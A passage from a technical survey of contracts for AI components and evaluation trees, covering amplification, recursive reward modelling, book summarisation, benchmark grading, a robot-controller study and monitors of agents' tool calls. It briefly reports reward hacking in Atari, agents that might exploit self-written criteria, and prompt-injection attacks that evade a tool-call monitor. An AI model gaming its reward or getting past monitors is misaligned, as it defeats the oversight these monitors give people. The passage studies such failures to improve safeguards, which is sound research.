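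Thirty clean trials, as in the robot's ordinary runs, therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Bounding it at 1% takes 299 clean trials, and bounding it at 0.25% takes 1,197. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one trial fails, the 0.25% bound takes about 1,900 trials.

Now suppose that a system has twenty components and should fail in at most 5% of runs. By the first-failure bound, it is enough if each component fails in at most 0.25%. There are several ways to get there, all of which assume that no trial fails:

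| What is tested | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|
| The whole system, to 5% | 59 |
| Each component to 0.25%, with 95% confidence in each | 23,940 |
| Each component to 0.25%, with 95% confidence in all twenty at once | 47,880 |
| Each component 60 times, with the results pooled | 1,200 |

The third row is the fair comparison with the first, because twenty separate claims, each at 95% confidence, leave a good chance that at least one is wrong. Separate budgets require about 800 times as many trials as testing the whole system. They require that many because they guard against every component being as bad as its own tests allow, which is very unlikely to be true of all twenty.

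Pooling the components' results removes the need for most of these trials. If each component is tested *N* times, the probability of seeing no failures is at most e^(−*Ns*), where *s* is the sum of the components' failure rates. With 60 trials each, that probability would be below 5% if *s* were above 5%. But the pooled result gives little information about any one component, whose own 60 trials bound its failure rate only at about 4.9%. A supplier who has to promise a rate of at most 0.25% still needs all 1,197 trials.

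Whole-system tests are better when they are possible and somebody can tell whether the result is right. Component tests make more sense when a trial of one component takes far fewer resources than a run of the system, when the same component goes into many systems, or when nobody can reliably judge the whole, which is also the reason for sampling nodes of an evaluation tree. Proofs reduce both the number of contracts to test and the number of trials each remaining contract needs. If engineers can prove ten of the twenty contracts, the other ten can share the 5% and need only 598 trials each at 95% confidence. The total is then 5,980 trials, about a quarter of the 23,940 needed without proofs.

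All these numbers depend on the trials being independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of a language-model agent depends on what came before it, so thirty steps of one task do not count as thirty independent trials. They also note that replacing the underlying model leaves the contracts in place but requires new estimates of how often they hold. If all twenty components use the same model, updating it means repeating the tests for all twenty.

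## Recursive AI evaluation and its unstated contracts, 2018 to 2026

Component tests are most useful when nobody can reliably judge the whole system. People who train AI models often have this problem. Most training methods reward a model for good answers, so someone has to recognise a good answer, which a person may be unable to do for a city's transport plan or a long piece of research. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed splitting such judgements into smaller ones. The result is an *evaluation tree*, in which each node is a subtask that may have subtasks of its own, and the answers to lower nodes help to answer higher ones.

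Whoever handles a node relies on the answers from its children, and whoever handles its parent relies on the result. Every node therefore has an assumption and a guarantee, even if nobody wrote them down. The researchers who designed these trees did not describe them as contracts, so the contracts below are an interpretation of their designs.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification. To answer a hard question, a person thinks of easier subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and decides on an answer after reading the replies. The model then learns to give that answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it for slightly harder questions.

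One of the paper's examples is comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits further into likely passenger numbers, capacity and delays. Combining the replies requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn these too. Nobody builds the whole tree of questions, because each round of training uses only one split and one combination. For the lower levels, the model relies on skills it has already learned.

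Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model is given a fixed shuffle of 64 cards and must work out where a card ends up after up to 63 repetitions. For 12 shuffles, the program asks where the card is after 6, then where a card in that position ends up after 6 more. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split and combine questions, depending on the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But these problems are easy to split, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real ones.

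Each copy of the model assumes that it has received the right question, and the parent assumes that every reply is correct. If the first reply about the cards is wrong, the second copy may correctly answer a question about the wrong card. By the first-failure bound, doubling the number of shuffles can double the error rate. An error rate of 1% for two or three shuffles could grow to 16% for 32 or more. In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

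The program sometimes checked a reply before using it. To find the distance between two points in a network, it asked for the first stop on the shortest route. If that stop was not next to the starting point, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. This check covered only part of what the program relied on, because a neighbouring point in the wrong direction would also pass.

### Recursive reward modelling

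*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes dividing up the work of judging an answer rather than producing it. In reward modelling, people rate an AI agent's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to get high predicted ratings. When the work is too hard for people to rate unaided, they get help from agents already trained on narrower tasks. For example, rating a fantasy novel normally requires reading all of it, but separate helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar, and assess the characters and the prose. People train these helpers by reward modelling too, if necessary with help from still simpler agents.

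The helper that summarises plots assumes that the novel is similar to its training texts. The person rating the novel assumes that the summary includes anything in the plot that would change the rating, and that the helpers' reports together cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues state this last requirement themselves. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, the new agent may do anything with it. For example, if no helper checks whether the novel is original, the agent could earn top ratings for a copied book even though every helper did its job perfectly. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could look for omissions.

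A helper's measured reliability also applies only to the mix of inputs on which people tested it. Training is likely to make this mix worse, because it rewards the new agent for work that the helpers overrate. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the model that predicted ratings. The predicted ratings kept rising while the agent's real score collapsed.

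They leave open whether one agent's small mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the errors stay bounded, they say, one could argue by induction that every agent in the series does what its users want. That argument is not circular, since each agent relies only on earlier ones. But they also suggest that training all the agents together may be more practical. Each helper would then learn from the work of the agent it helps to judge, and that agent would learn from ratings that depend on the helper, so a simple induction over the series would no longer be enough.

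In 2026, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* said it was still too early to tell whether recursive reward modelling works better for deployed agents than its main alternatives. Those are training that scores each step of a model's reasoning, and debate between models.

### Two hundred passages of a book

Both proposals depend on people being able to judge something large by judging small pieces of it. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument and could not see the review. Judgements of the main claim without supporting steps were no better than chance. Judgements that combined one or two levels of steps were better, but they identified only some of the invalid arguments.

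Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a tree for a much larger task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary was left. The input for each summary also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context.

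The people who trained the model did not have to read the books. The researchers picked one node, generated its inputs with their best model, and asked a person either to write a summary or to choose the better of two. Comparing two summaries of a passage took about two minutes, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours. Feedback on one node did not affect the reward for any other. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so nobody compared the result with the book.

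Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data, and rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its average score was well below that of summaries written by people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* omitted his presidency.

Whole-book summaries also received much lower ratings than the summaries at individual nodes. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. If each of about 220 nodes independently had a 1% chance of a mistake, only 11% of trees would be free of mistakes. Many mistakes disappear because later summaries leave out the detail, but others cause further mistakes at higher nodes. People also agreed less with one another when they worked from less coherent summaries, so feedback was less reliable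 at higher levels.

A node at the lowest level assumes that its passage and the earlier summaries contain everything needed to understand the passage. Its parent relies on two guarantees, that the summary is accurate and that it includes everything that will matter later.

If the summaries at every level are faithful to their inputs, the final one is faithful to the book, unless a passage is misleading without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A person who saw only that passage might well approve the summary, and every summary built on it could then repeat the mistake faithfully and get a good rating.

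Coverage does not carry over from the parts to the whole, even if every node summarizes its own text correctly. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which love or resentment builds up through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every node is right to leave it out, and the final summary misses a major theme. The parent needs the summary to contain whatever matters to the book, but a node at the lowest level cannot guarantee this because it has no information about the later chapters. It is in the same position as the front end that could not adjust its speed to a database it had not yet queried.

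### Letting judges see further down

Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read only a short text at a time, and because it would have complicated the software and the work. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) did let judges see the earlier material. They tested a chain of critiques rather than a tree. One person writes a critique comparing two answers to a question, another compares two such critiques, and a third may compare two critiques of critiques. Each sees the question, the original answers and any earlier critiques.

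On 64 multiple-choice questions from school mathematics tests, people who worked alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% for those who compared answers, 91% for those who compared critiques, and 94% one level further up. Some of this gain comes from the extra work, since a majority vote among seven separate answers reached 86%.

The results were less clear when an AI model wrote the answers and critiques for harder questions. With the larger of two models, people's accuracy in mathematics rose from 44% to 70% at the second level of critique, then fell to 66% at the third. The model's own answers were right 63% of the time, so people with critiques did better than people or the model alone. Although the fall at the third level amounts to only a few questions, the results do not support the idea that each extra level makes judging easier. Wen and colleagues also did not test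 whether a judge can rely on a lower node's guarantee alone, because their judges could always look at the original answers.

### Grading only the leaves

Several recent benchmarks grade only the lowest nodes of a tree, called leaves, and calculate every other score from them. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of research papers. Its trees for 20 papers have 8,316 leaves, and each tree took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors. *PaperBench* states the condition that makes the calculated scores valid: if all of a node's children are satisfied, so is the node. This condition depends on how the task was split, so grading the leaves more accurately cannot show whether it holds. For *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, people checked it separately by deciding whether each tree was logically sound and matched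 the task before they judged the leaves.

The rule for combining scores also matters. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, some children are critical. If any critical child scores less than 1, its parent scores 0. Otherwise the parent's score is the average of its non-critical children, or 1 if it has none. Suppose a judge grades a perfect answer on twenty critical leaves, any of which can reduce the whole score to 0, and grades each leaf correctly 99% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the answer will score 0 about 18% of the time. A plain average would avoid this, but an answer with one fatal flaw among the twenty leaves would then score 0.95.

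There is some evidence that splitting a judgement makes it more accurate. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaces one broad score for AI health advisers with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Its agreement with six experts was 0.876, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.291 for a method already in use. The experts could judge these answers themselves, so the result does not show how well such a tree works when nobody can judge the whole answer.

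### Agents that write the criteria first

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, came closer to written contracts. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to split tasks, carry out the subtasks and judge the results. Before a parent agent delegates a subtask to a child agent, it writes a weighted list of success criteria, which is fixed once the child starts. Another copy of the model then scores the child's work. The score is 0 if the child did not complete the subtask, and otherwise the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with scores of 1 and 0.5 give 0.85. The overall score is the child's reward in training.

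The researchers used two text-based games. In one, agents craft items from recipes, and in the other, several agents coordinate in a shared world. They compared their method with an earlier one in which a program or an outside model marks each subtask as a pass or a fail:

| How the agents trained | Crafting tasks solved | Coordination tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from outside | 68.9% | 51.9% |
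| Criteria, with no training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Criteria, with training in writing them | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful splits | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Writing criteria in advance therefore helped little until the model had learned to write good ones. To teach it, Lyu and colleagues had several copies attempt the same subtask, used a program or an outside model to decide which attempts had succeeded, and rewarded criteria that scored the successful attempts higher. They also tried rewarding criteria for spreading the scores out. This cut success at crafting to 65.8%, probably because scores can be spread widely without ranking the successful attempts highest. In the coordination game, the full method needed about 36,000 judgements from the outside model, compared with 148,000 for the earlier method.

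The criteria state a guarantee but no assumption. They record what the parent expects, but not what the child needs from its parent and the other children, or what the child must leave undisturbed. In a shared world, a child could meet all its criteria and still use up something another child needs. Preservation obligations are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

The reward for useful splits does not fill this gap. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation receives credit in proportion to the share of the tree's leaves below it. The reward therefore measures how much work was delegated, but not whether meeting all the children's criteria would complete the parent's task. Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model on two artificial games, and they acknowledge that a model which both writes and applies its own criteria might learn to exploit them.

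### When the parts are right but the total is wrong

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing methods can handle one of the hardest judgements, whether a new AI system is safe. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But some subtasks remain matters of opinion, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether safety research can be split this way.

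They also object that these methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that may be wrong for the same reason. Ten papers that conclude a model is safe may be little better than one if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, just as a second reviewer adds little if it is a copy of the first. Each paper may still state its own uncertainty correctly, but no paper alone can guarantee that it is independent of the others, and checking them one at a time may not reveal that they aren't independent.

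Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer but the judges cannot. The experts' answers would show when a combined judgement is wrong, even if every separate judgement looks reasonable.

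## Contracts for AI agents and the components they build

The agents that Lyu and colleagues trained wrote down what each child should deliver, but not what it had to leave undisturbed. Damera and colleagues show the effect such an omission can have. They asked a language model to supply one component of a simulated warehouse robot whose other components were already fixed, and compared three ways of describing the task.

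### One robot, three task descriptions

The robot drives a 12-metre route to a dock while a worker crosses its path. It must stay at least 0.40 m from the worker, never exceed 0.5 m/s, and stop in the dock within 90 seconds. Three of its components are fixed: perception reports where the worker is, localisation estimates the robot's position, and the drive carries out commands. The missing component is the controller, which sets the robot's speed and rate of turn.

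Each fixed component has a contract. Perception guarantees that its reports are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 m, but only if the robot turns at no more than 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) a second while someone is in view. Localisation guarantees accuracy at rest only if the robot has not turned faster than 1.0 radian a second in the two seconds before it stopped.

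A task description can therefore mislead a designer in two ways. If it leaves out the tolerances in the neighbours' guarantees, the controller may trust a report that is old or slightly wrong. If it leaves out their assumptions, the controller may turn so fast that their guarantees no longer apply. The three descriptions differed on both points:

- The derived requirement was the quotient of the robot's contract by the contracts of the fixed components, rewritten in terms of signals that the controller can observe. It covered the tolerances and included the turning limits as preservation obligations.
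- The mission-only requirement covered the speed limit, the distance to the worker and the dock. It treated every report as exact and current.
- The plain-language task gave the robot's requirement and all the neighbours' limits in words, without formulas, and left the designer to work out the safety margins.

The derived requirement starts from 0.40 m and adds margins of 0.30 m for perception's error and 0.02 m each for the drive and the worker's movement, for a total of 0.74 m. It also allows for movement since the last report. If that report is 0.40 seconds old and the next command is 0.05 seconds away, a worker approaching at 1.5 m/s covers 0.675 m and the robot at full speed covers 0.225 m. The reported distance must then be at least 1.64 m, compared with 0.40 m under the mission-only requirement.

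The language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, first made six attempts to write a whole controller and six to write a module that adjusts an existing controller's commands. None passed the tests, whichever description the model had. The researchers then let it choose from 384 ready-made designs, so the results show how well it could select a controller rather than write one.

### What the model chose

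The researchers tested the designs in 482 simulated scenarios, with simple stand-ins for the three neighbours. The stand-ins performed ideally under the mission-only requirement, but as badly as their contracts allow under the other two descriptions.

Only 12 of the 384 designs met the derived requirement, and all 12 kept the robot within its own requirement when the neighbours were at their limits. The mission-only requirement accepted 112 designs, of which 88 failed under those conditions. The other 24 were safe, so the derived requirement rejected at least 12 safe designs. It is this strict because its margins have to cover the worst case that the controller cannot observe.

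These are the model's selections and how they did in the full simulation, with the real neighbours in place:

| Task description | Safe with neighbours at their limits? | Ordinary runs passed | Runs passed in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | Yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 |
| Mission only, first selection | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run |
| Mission only, later selection | No | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 |
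| Plain language | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run |

The model's first choice under the mission-only requirement was safe. The researchers asked it twenty more times, and three of those choices were unsafe. The table shows the first of these three. A random pick from the 112 designs would be unsafe 79% of the time, so the model did much better than chance, perhaps because it left more room around a person than the description required.

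The researchers had searched for difficult conditions that stayed within every neighbour's contract. Four successes under those conditions are weak evidence on their own, because a design that failed as often as the unsafe one would still pass four runs in a row about 28% of the time. Stronger evidence is that the design chosen under the derived requirement passed all 482 scenarios with the neighbours at their limits, and never came within 1.4 m of the worker in the full simulation.

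The plain-language result suggests that a language model does not need a formally derived requirement. The plain-language task contained the same facts about the neighbours, and the model chose a safe design from it. However, both descriptions came with realistic stand-ins, which the mission-only condition lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a better description from the effect of better tests.

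The quotient's remaining advantage is that a program computes it, so nobody has to remember each neighbour's limits or update them by hand. In a smaller test with 288 designs, the researchers doubled the permitted age of perception's reports to 0.80 seconds. The number of safe designs fell from 24 to 12, and the quotient accepted exactly those 12. The mission-only requirement still accepted the same 120 designs, while the version rewritten for the controller's own signals rejected all 288, including the 12 safe ones.

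### What ideal neighbours hide

A test with ideal stand-ins puts the controller only in situations where every report is exact and current. Damera and colleagues prove that no such test can expose certain faults. Suppose one controller meets the derived requirement, and another behaves identically when the neighbours are ideal but endangers the worker when a report is slightly wrong. The two never behave differently during the test, so they must get the same result, however many runs the test includes and whatever property it checks.

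The second controller in the proof may need information that no real controller has. But the researchers also wrote an ordinary program that followed the mission-only requirement exactly. It passed an early version of the tests with ideal neighbours. In the full simulation, it came too close to the worker in all 30 ordinary runs and touched the worker in 29.

The unsafe design failed six times because it did not allow for the tolerances in its neighbours' contracts. Every neighbour kept its guarantee in those runs, but none performed perfectly. Testing with stand-ins that behave at the limits of the neighbours' contracts can reveal this kind of fault. When the researchers had tested the same design this way, it failed 8 of the 482 scenarios.

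Broken assumptions are harder to notice because an ideal stand-in for localisation works however the controller behaves, like the simulated database that always answers within 60 ms. The researchers demonstrated this with a controller that spins at 1.2 radians a second just before docking. It passed every mission-only scenario but failed every scenario under the derived requirement. In all nine full simulations, the robot stopped 0.26 m from the dock, outside the permitted 0.10 m, yet its position estimate was in the dock and the mission was reported as a success.

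Checking the controller's rate of turn would catch this, but only if the tester knows the limit. Even the researchers' reference controller turned at 1.9 radians a second at first, and they found the mistake only when they tested it against the derived requirement.

The derived requirement is also only as good as the contracts it comes from. Before judging any design, the researchers had to change four of the limits and repair the perception component. They later had the model write part of the perception system to a derived requirement. The code's first live run exposed a case the tests had left out, a missing laser scan. After the researchers added that case to the tests, the model's revised code passed all 30 live runs.

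### When the model has to write the contracts

Unlike the robot study, which supplied the contracts and required a component, *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) supplies the code and requires a model to write the contracts. Its benchmark, DafnyCOMP, uses Dafny, a programming language in which each function can have preconditions and postconditions and a verifier checks the code against them. Each program has two to five functions, with the output of one feeding the next. The researchers delete the existing contracts, and the model must write new ones with which the whole program passes the verifier.

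In one example, a function adds up the digits of a number and the next function requires a non-negative input. The sum is never negative, but the model left this out of the first function's contract. The verifier could not prove that the second function's precondition held, so it rejected the program even though both functions were correct.

The best of 13 models produced working contracts for 7% of the 300 programs within eight attempts. The published scores average about 1.3%, although Xu and colleagues quote 3.69%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported that the best model reached only 2% on the 300 chains and results remained poor on 100 further programs with more complicated connections.

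They sorted 900 failures from the first version by cause:

- In 39.2%, a contract was missing a condition, or had one that was too weak or too strong, so that the functions no longer fitted together.
- In 21.7%, the contracts or other annotations contradicted the code. One model asserted that 0 is at least 1.
- In 14.1%, the model lost the thread of an inductive argument, for example about what stays true each time a loop repeats.
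- The remaining 25% had other causes, such as syntax errors and timeouts.

Models do far better on DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark that mostly tests functions one at a time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score there rose from about 68% to about 89%, and that about 96% of the tasks could be solved by at least one of the models tested. Some of the gap between the benchmarks may come from the difficulty of writing any contract, even for a single function. DafnyCOMP removes the contracts, while DafnyBench leaves them in place and removes hints that help the verifier.

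Xu and colleagues think the low scores reveal a limitation in the models' architecture, but the way they built the benchmark makes this doubtful. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate Python programs into Dafny one fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of correction based on the verifier's feedback. This worked for 564 of 1,200 programs (47%), and the benchmark's 300 programs come from those 564. But when the same model had to restore the contracts, it succeeded on only 3.3% within eight attempts. Translation was easier in one way, because the model could adapt the code to suit its contracts, but the difference still suggests that small steps and feedback matter a great deal. The 13 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

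### Checking every tool call

A contract can also restrict what an agent does while it works. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which monitors an agent's tool calls, the requests through which it sends emails, makes payments or changes files. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent makes no refund before approval and none above $42. ContrAgent turns the contract into a finite automaton that follows the session. If the agent requests a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before the tool runs and sends the agent the reason.

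The same automaton can score a recording of a finished session. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for safety guarantees, checking the session live and checking its recording find the same violations as long as the assumption held. A liveness guarantee, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", can't be violated until the session ends, so before then ContrAgent can only remind the agent of what it still has to do.

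This result is about the monitor, not the agent. It assumes that the surrounding software reports every call accurately, and it cannot show that the contracts contain the right rules. A language model drafted the contracts for the experiments, and people reviewed them.

The main experiment used customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Written procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others:

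| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker agent, written instructions blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But ContrAgent's contracts came from the same procedures that determine which tasks are forbidden, which makes a high score easier to reach. The contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions by 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules the contracts did not cover.

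A monitor of tool calls also cannot catch harm that involves no suspicious call. In another test, the researchers replayed sessions in which attackers had hidden instructions in text that the agent would read. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call; some, for example, only distracted the agent from its work.

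The choice of rules can also largely determine a score. In a second set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but never without breaking a rule. Most of the violations were of a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule removed, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts without breaking the remaining rules on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three fields.

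ContrAgent checks each contract separately. Xiao and colleagues leave rules for combining the contracts of several agents to future work.

### A proof before every call

Some requirements are hard to turn into rules about individual calls. For example, a traveller may care only that the total cost stays within a budget, and any limit on single payments would rule out some good plans. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires the agent to prove that each call respects the contract. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and makes the call only if the proof is valid. The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

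In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the designated consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. After a booking of €900, the agent can prove that another of €1,100, including fees, respects the budget, but no valid proof exists for €1,101. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock rejects the call because it also lacks a valid proof. This check does not depend on detecting the fraud or on the agent's intentions.

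Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, and have formalized the theory in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, but it does assume that the proof checker and the Airlock's software are correct. Protection in the real world also requires that the tools' descriptions match what the tools do and that the parties have written down what they really want.

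Judgements that no formula can express need a further assumption. For the hotel ratings, both parties agree in advance on a language model and a prompt, and the contract takes the model's rating as correct. If the model gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can still validly prove that it is allowed to book that hotel.

Ciliberto and colleagues list no experiment among their contributions. The theory guarantees that nothing forbidden happens, but an agent that cannot find the necessary proofs will get nothing done, and it is unknown how often this would happen.

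Checks before an action are also limited because some relevant facts emerge only later. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot instructed to visit three rooms. A check of the plan can confirm that it follows the instructions, but only a later observation shows that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and whether the robot moves safely becomes clear only while it is moving. They conclude that a safe agent needs three separate layers of checks. No check can use information that does not exist yet, but they count a single program that checks at all three stages as containing the three layers, so their conclusion is partly a matter of definition. The Airlock instead requires a proof that covers every response its model of the tool allows, so it rejects some calls that would have turned out well.

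### Agents that rely on one another's promises

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets one agent use another's guarantee as its own assumption, which neither of the previous two methods does. It applies to teams of agents that learn by trial and error. A *shield* removes unsafe actions from an agent's options, both during training and afterwards.

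Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. But the team may do better if the first agent chooses 1, which it can do safely if the second agent promises always to choose 0.

In general, each agent's contract assumes that all the others keep their promises, which is circular. Adalat and colleagues make the reasoning sound by checking all the promises together:

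1. They combine a model of the environment with a monitor for each promise, and start with every joint state of this system.
2. They delete any state in which a promise is already broken. They also delete any state where it is impossible to give every agent at least one permitted action such that all combinations of permitted actions lead only to remaining states.
3. They repeat step 2 until no more states disappear.
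4. They accept the contracts if the starting state is still there and the promises together imply the safety requirement for the whole team.

From any remaining state, every combination of permitted actions leads to a remaining state, so no agent can be the first to break a promise. Once training starts, each agent needs only its own list of permitted actions. The agents can also switch to another accepted set of contracts between training episodes to find which promises lead to the highest reward.

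The proof assumes that the model of the environment is accurate and finite, and that each agent can work out its permitted actions from what it observes. It covers only safety properties. Although the agents act separately, the check that makes this safe, step 2, works through the joint states of the whole system. The method therefore loses the main advantage of checking components separately, and state explosion remains a problem.

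The experiments measured reward because the theorem already covers safety. Adalat and colleagues compared 15 variants of learning algorithms in six simulated environments. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, adding contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a team with central control. In three of the environments, the safety requirement could not be divided into ordinary separate shields. In one of these, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner can enter safely only if it can rely on the others to stay on the plates.

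Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, avoid the joint check by making a stronger assumption, that any agent without a current subtask can idle without disturbing the others. This assumption lets agents learn their subtasks separately, under contracts that give each subtask a time limit and a required probability of success. Their teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, and comparable methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train.

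### Splitting until the parts can be checked

Most of these methods take the division into components or agents as given, although Klukas and Neary use an algorithm to split a team's task into subtasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes dividing a task according to what can be verified. Under its rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can precisely verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each piece suits an available verification method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

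They also want contracts to protect both sides. An agent that accepts a task should receive compensation if the client cancels it, and should be able to renegotiate if circumstances change. The assumption in an assume-guarantee contract protects a component in a similar way.

Negotiating, writing and verifying contracts takes effort, so Tomašev and colleagues propose skipping the process for short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results. They report no experiments showing where this threshold should lie or whether the rule improves results.

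The rule may also fail to produce verifiable pieces. Tomašev and colleagues cite designing a compelling logo as a highly subjective task, and say such tasks usually need repeated human feedback. Splitting the job into colours, shapes and lettering would make each piece smaller, but people could still disagree about each one.

The rule does not require anyone to show that the components' contracts together imply the contract of the whole system, even when each component is easy to verify. One method it allows is automated testing of single components, and 88 unsafe robot controllers passed tests of that kind.

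## Writing and checking subtask contracts in an evaluation tree

Like the robot, an evaluation tree can fail if people check every subtask but not how they fit together. The rules for programs and circuits suggest what a check of the fit should cover. Applying those rules to people and language models is mostly inference, because the proofs are about programs and circuits, and the main example here is invented.

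### What a subtask contract contains

Suppose a government introduced a levy on emissions from large factories and power stations in 2020, and analysts later reported that the levy had cut those emissions by 12%. They found that the plants emitted 50.0 million tonnes in 2019 and 44.0 million in 2024. They assume that emissions would have stayed at the 2019 level without the levy, so they attribute the whole drop of 6.0 million tonnes, or 12%, to it.

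Someone has to decide whether to accept this conclusion, and splits the judgement into three subtasks: the report's sources, its figures and its method. The contract for a subtask needs three parts:

- **What the judge may rely on.** These are the inputs and definitions that the judge receives and does not have to check.
- **What a pass guarantees**, and how precisely.
- **What the judge must not disturb**, because another judge relies on it. This is a preservation obligation, like the turning limits that Damera and colleagues derived for the robot's controller.

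The contract for the whole judgement comes first. It defines the cut as the percentage by which emissions in 2024 fell short of what they would have been without the levy. A pass guarantees that the cut was between 10% and 14%. The judge may rely on the official register of plants that pay the levy. The subtasks could then have these contracts:

| Subtask | May rely on | A pass guarantees | Must not disturb |
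|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The register and the emissions inventory that the report cites | The inventory's totals for these plants are within 0.5% of their true emissions in 2019 and 2024 | The register |
| Figures | The register and the inventory | The inventory's totals for these plants are 50.0 and 44.0 million tonnes | The list of plants in each total |
| Method | The register and the report's description of its method | Without the levy, emissions in 2024 would have been within 1% of the true 2019 level | The totals |

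No judge here needs another judge's result. The figures judge has to establish what the inventory contains, whether or not the inventory is accurate. The method judge has to compare two years but does not need the total for either.

Judges also need a verdict for when they cannot tell. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits long research tasks among AI agents and allows verdicts of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the method judge cannot work out what would have happened without the levy, "fail" would be wrong, because the cut may still have been 12%.

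Judges who correct mistakes as they go can interfere with one another. Suppose a cement works that emitted 2.5 million tonnes a year closed in 2022 for reasons unrelated to the levy. The correct baseline, the estimate of emissions without the levy, is then 47.5 million tonnes, and the true cut is 7.4%. The figures judge and the method judge both notice at the same time that nobody has allowed for the closure. The figures judge takes the cement works out of the 2019 total, while the method judge subtracts 2.5 million tonnes from the baseline. Together they have subtracted the same emissions twice, which gives a baseline of 45.0 million tonnes and a cut of 2.2%.

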